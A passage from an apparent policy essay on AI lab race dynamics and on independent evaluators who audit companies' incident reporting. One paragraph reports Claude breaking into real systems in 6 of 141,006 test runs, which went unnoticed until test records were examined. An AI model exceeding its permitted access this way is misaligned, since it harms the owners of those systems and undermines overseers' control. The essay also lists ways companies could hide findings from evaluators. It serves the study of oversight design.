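- With intermediate trust, they may stop at once or race to disaster, depending on what each expects.
- With high trust, two rational firms very rarely race forever. Halving the odds that a rival is reckless cuts the probability to about a quarter.

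Faster detection can make things worse when trust is intermediate. If A will hear almost immediately that D has stopped, A loses little by waiting for D to go first. D can reason the same way, so neither stops. Detection must become even faster before stopping immediately is stable again.

An exchange of incident reports could affect how much its members trust each other, even though it doesn't require anyone to stop. A rival that reports its own embarrassing failures for a year is probably not reckless. However, the model has only two firms, and a firm that stops can never restart. Real developers can quickly resume a paused training run, so their rivals would need continuing evidence that they were still holding back.

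### What an outside evaluator could see

Amodei's first proposal was to place independent evaluators inside the leading companies, where they would have much the same access as an employee to internal systems, training and safety practices. He suggested organisations such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Altman said OpenAI would bring in evaluators too. They would mainly judge how safely a company works, but they could also check whether it tells its partners what it knows.

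The simplest method would be to compare the company's internal list of incidents with the reports it sent to the group. If B has withheld 5% of the incidents on its list, an evaluator who checks 60 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing report. If B has withheld only 1%, the chance is 45%. The evaluator should also ask why a report is missing, because B may have had a good reason to wait, such as a vulnerability that nobody has fixed yet.

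This method can't find an incident that the company never noticed. In May 2026, comparing Anthropic's incident list with its reports would have missed the Irregular breaches, because Anthropic didn't know about them. The evaluator would have had to read the test records. Claude had broken into real systems in 6 of 141,006 runs, so a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only a 4% chance of including one of them. For an even chance, the evaluator would have needed to read more than 15,000. Software that searched every run for connections to the open internet would have worked much better, but somebody would have had to think of searching for those connections first.

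Evaluators could also interview engineers in confidence, and follow a report to the other members to see whether they made the repair.

Some knowledge would stay hidden even from a very good evaluator. Engineers may discuss a problem only in person, and audit penalties for unreported incidents give them a reason to avoid written records. A company can decide not to run a test whose result it would have to share. It can also describe a safety finding as capability research, which the agreement doesn't cover, and that description may be accurate if the method improves both safety and capability. A secret project on computers that the evaluator doesn't know about would not appear in the records the evaluator can read.

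Evaluators could also leak information. A person who works inside A this year and D next year will remember how A trains its models. Separate teams for each company would reduce that risk but make it harder to notice that A and D have the same flaw. As a compromise, the teams could exchange only short descriptions of flaws and repairs, with no launch dates, prices or training details. This would limit capability diffusion and remove most of the information that worries competition lawyers.
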